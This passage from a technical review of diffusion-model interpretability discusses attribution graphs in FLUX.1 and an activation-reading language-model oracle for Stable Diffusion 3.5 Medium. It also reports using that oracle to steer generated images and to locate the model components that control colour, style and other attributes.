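The second row is good evidence that FLUX.1 can change colour separately from the object. The red feature alone corrected many pictures without destroying any object. Li and colleagues found no whole blocks specific to colour in three diffusion transformers, so this result suggests that the specialisation lies in smaller parts within blocks.

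The separation failed for "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where reversing the features from the graph destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures, perhaps because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. Reversing the graph's features was not clearly better than reversing those chosen by co-activation at producing the requested colour (the difference of 5.4 points was not statistically significant), but it destroyed fewer objects. The researchers multiplied each feature's activation by −80. As with Park and colleagues' weakened heads, this shows that the features can alter the colour but not that the model needs them.

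Style again had several components. A watercolour feature in block 11 traced back to features for steam and clouds, bright mixed colours, light haze and pastel shades. Strengthening or weakening these components together changed the style without changing the subject. The evidence consists of example pictures, but it fits Lei and Yao's difficulty in removing a style through a few features.

The graphs also show that the prompt loses influence during denoising. Across 20 target features, text accounted for 89.9 per cent of the contributions at the first of four steps and 5.4 per cent at the last. Reversing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat in 72.2 per cent of pictures, but reversing them during the last two never removed it. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text's share also fell, but by less, and was still 36.1 per cent at the end.

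Each graph explains one feature at one position and step rather than a whole picture. For image features, earlier features account for only 46 per cent of the total in the simplified graphs. The graphs also exclude all 38 of FLUX.1's single-stream blocks. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their examples, so the examples are not representative.

### A language model that reads activations

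*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026) introduced the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, a language model that answers questions about an image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is still generating. The researchers adapted Llama 3.1 8B and added a small network that condenses the activations at 1,024 image positions into 64 vectors. The language model receives these vectors in place of 64 tokens, followed by the question.

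The training data came from 500,000 generated pictures, each with about five question-answer pairs, for a total of about 2.5 million pairs. For each picture, two pairs were about details in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing when the prompt mentions a bicycle. The other three were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a". GPT-5.6 Luna, another language model, wrote the pairs and removed many questions whose answers it could guess from the wording.

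The team trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. At step 6 the latent is still about 91 per cent noise. They tested the oracles on 1,000 new pictures, with 3,000 questions of each kind. For step 6, a second language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the answers as follows:

| Information given with the question | Correct, details in the prompt | Correct, details left open |
|---|---|---|
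| Nothing | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from another picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Picture decoded at step 6 | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Activations from the right picture | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The oracle answered more questions correctly about details the prompt left open than about details it specified, but many of those answers were easier to guess. Adding the activations to the question raised accuracy by 43 points for prompted details and 31 points for unprompted ones, so prompted details seem easier to read from the activations at this stage. At later steps, accuracy stayed about the same for prompted details and generally rose for unprompted ones.

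The oracle's advantage over the decoded picture is harder to interpret, because the questions in that row were answered by a general vision-language model that lacked the oracle's long training on this task. That model might have done better with similar training on blurred pictures.

The team divided the unprompted questions into 12 categories. The oracle's answers about layout, lighting, viewpoint and the presence of objects improved little after step 6, because they were already fairly good. Its answers about colour, texture, clothing and the exact kind of object improved much more. Most of the gain for colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, and most of the gain for the number of objects between steps 13 and 21.

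The colour result seems to conflict with evidence from Sammani and colleagues that colour becomes fixed early, possibly because the two tests differ. Sammani and colleagues measured how late a colour word could still change a table's colour, whereas these questions concern colours that the prompt didn't specify, including those of small objects. The oracle's early errors could also mean that it failed to read information that was already present, so a colour may become fixed before the oracle can identify it.

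### Steering through questions

The researchers also used the oracle to help change pictures. They asked it questions such as "What medium is the image made in?" and specified a desired answer, "Pencil", and an undesired one, "Photography". They then trained a LoRA on the image generator until its activations at step 6 made the oracle more likely to give the desired answer than the undesired one. Other questions, such as what the main subject is, helped keep the rest of the picture unchanged.

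They did this for four artistic styles, sepia tones, a plain background, golden evening light and rain. They compared the method with Concept Sliders, which trains a LoRA from a pair of opposing phrases, and with a version that replaced the oracle with a vision-language model. A large edit can succeed by replacing the whole scene, so they compared the methods under the same limits on how much the picture could change.

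| Limit on average change | Vision-language model | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

At the tightest limit, the oracle's success rate was more than twice that of Concept Sliders. Watercolour contributed most to this lead, with a success rate of 0.84 for the oracle and 0.19 for Concept Sliders. Concept Sliders did better for a plain background. The researchers tried only four strengths for Concept Sliders, each double the one before, and six more closely spaced ones for the oracle. Testing more closely spaced slider strengths might have found one just within the limit and narrowed the gap. The researchers also chose the best strengths on the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for the results.

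The experiment is evidence that the oracle reads something the image generator uses. If the oracle had relied on an accidental pattern in the activations, using it to train the generator would probably not have produced pencil drawings. However, none of the eight attributes is the colour of a particular object.

### Components that change an attribute

The team's last set of experiments returns to localisation. They divided blocks 0 to 20 of the model into 1,375 components, mainly attention heads and feed-forward layers. For each head they separated what it takes from text tokens from what it takes from image tokens. They then generated pairs of pictures from prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", with the same starting noise, and gave each component $c$ a score:

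$$\text{score}_c = \big(w_c^{\text{red}} - w_c^{\text{blue}}\big) \cdot g_c.$$

Here $w_c$ is the component's output in each run, and $g_c$ is the average gradient. The gradient estimates how much a small change in that output would move the oracle's answer from "blue" towards "red". If the output differs by $(2, 0)$ between the runs and the gradient is $(0.1, 0.5)$, the score is 0.2.

To check the scores, the researchers took new pairs of prompts and, at every step, replaced the highest-scoring components' outputs in one run with those from the other. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the attribute had changed, and unrecognisable pictures counted as failures. The averages cover 80 pairs for five attributes: door colour, saturation, style, wetness and main subject.

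| Components swapped | Random | Chosen with the vision-language model | Chosen with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

Swapping 32 components (2.3 per cent of the total) was usually enough to change the attribute. For door colour alone, the oracle did no better than the vision-language model at 16 or 32 components.

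Some of these components affect pictures in general. The feed-forward layers in early blocks, especially block 0, scored highly for every attribute at every step tested. Block 0 works directly on the latent, so copying its output throughout denoising may copy much of the picture it came from, a problem that also affects causal tracing. The pictures that received the copied components did come to resemble the ones that supplied them.

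A stricter test supports some specialisation. The team trained LoRAs on only eight components, selected for either the target attribute or the main subject. LoRAs trained on the attribute components had a success rate of 59.5 per cent at turning photographs into oil paintings, compared with 27.5 per cent for those trained on the subject components. For turning doors blue, the rates were 33.0 and 24.5 per cent, and eight random components gave 9.5 per cent. The evidence for specialised components is therefore weaker for colour than for style.

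Block 14 had the largest share of the score for door colour at all three steps. It also had a considerable share for style and saturation, so it isn't specific to colour. Which other components scored highly depended on the attribute.

All the oracle results come from a single model, with one training run for each of the three steps. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the training questions and judged most of the tests, so it could favour answers phrased like its own. This is less of a concern for the reading test, because Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with Luna's judgements on more than 90 per cent of the oracle's answers at step 6. Gemini did not judge the steering or swapping tests, and the team did not check the judgements against human ones.

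### Where the prompts return

Both a dictionary and the oracle can read an attribute without its name in the prompt, but researchers have usually used prompts that name the attribute to find where it is located. Surkov and colleagues ranked features with paired prompts, and Lei and Yao did so with matched sets. *DifFRACT* found some of its features by contrasting prompts, and the oracle's component scores depend on pairs such as "red door" and "blue door". These mixed methods combine prompt-free representations with prompt-dependent localisation.

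The result can depend on the choice of prompts. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features they had selected for styles, the styles were removed much more completely from pictures made with the prompts used to select those features than from other pictures. The features therefore represent the style partly as it appears in those prompts.

*CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on U-Net activations without labels, then learns a linear mapping from selected features to concepts that people have defined. This gives features usable names, but, as with linear probes, only for concepts on the researchers' list. *D-Scope* instead collects the image patches where each feature is most active, taking at most one per picture. These could show that a feature responds to red even when no caption contains the word, although someone still has to recognise what the patches have in common.

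The same difficulty affects the oracle's score for door colour. Block 14 may matter because it passes on the difference between the words "red" and "blue", and the door's colour could depend on other components when the prompt doesn't specify it. The oracle can read the colour in that case too, so the researchers could have compared red and blue doors that both came from "a photo of a door". But those pictures would need different starting noise, which would change much more than the door, so isolating the colour would take far more than the 16 pairs they used for each attribute.
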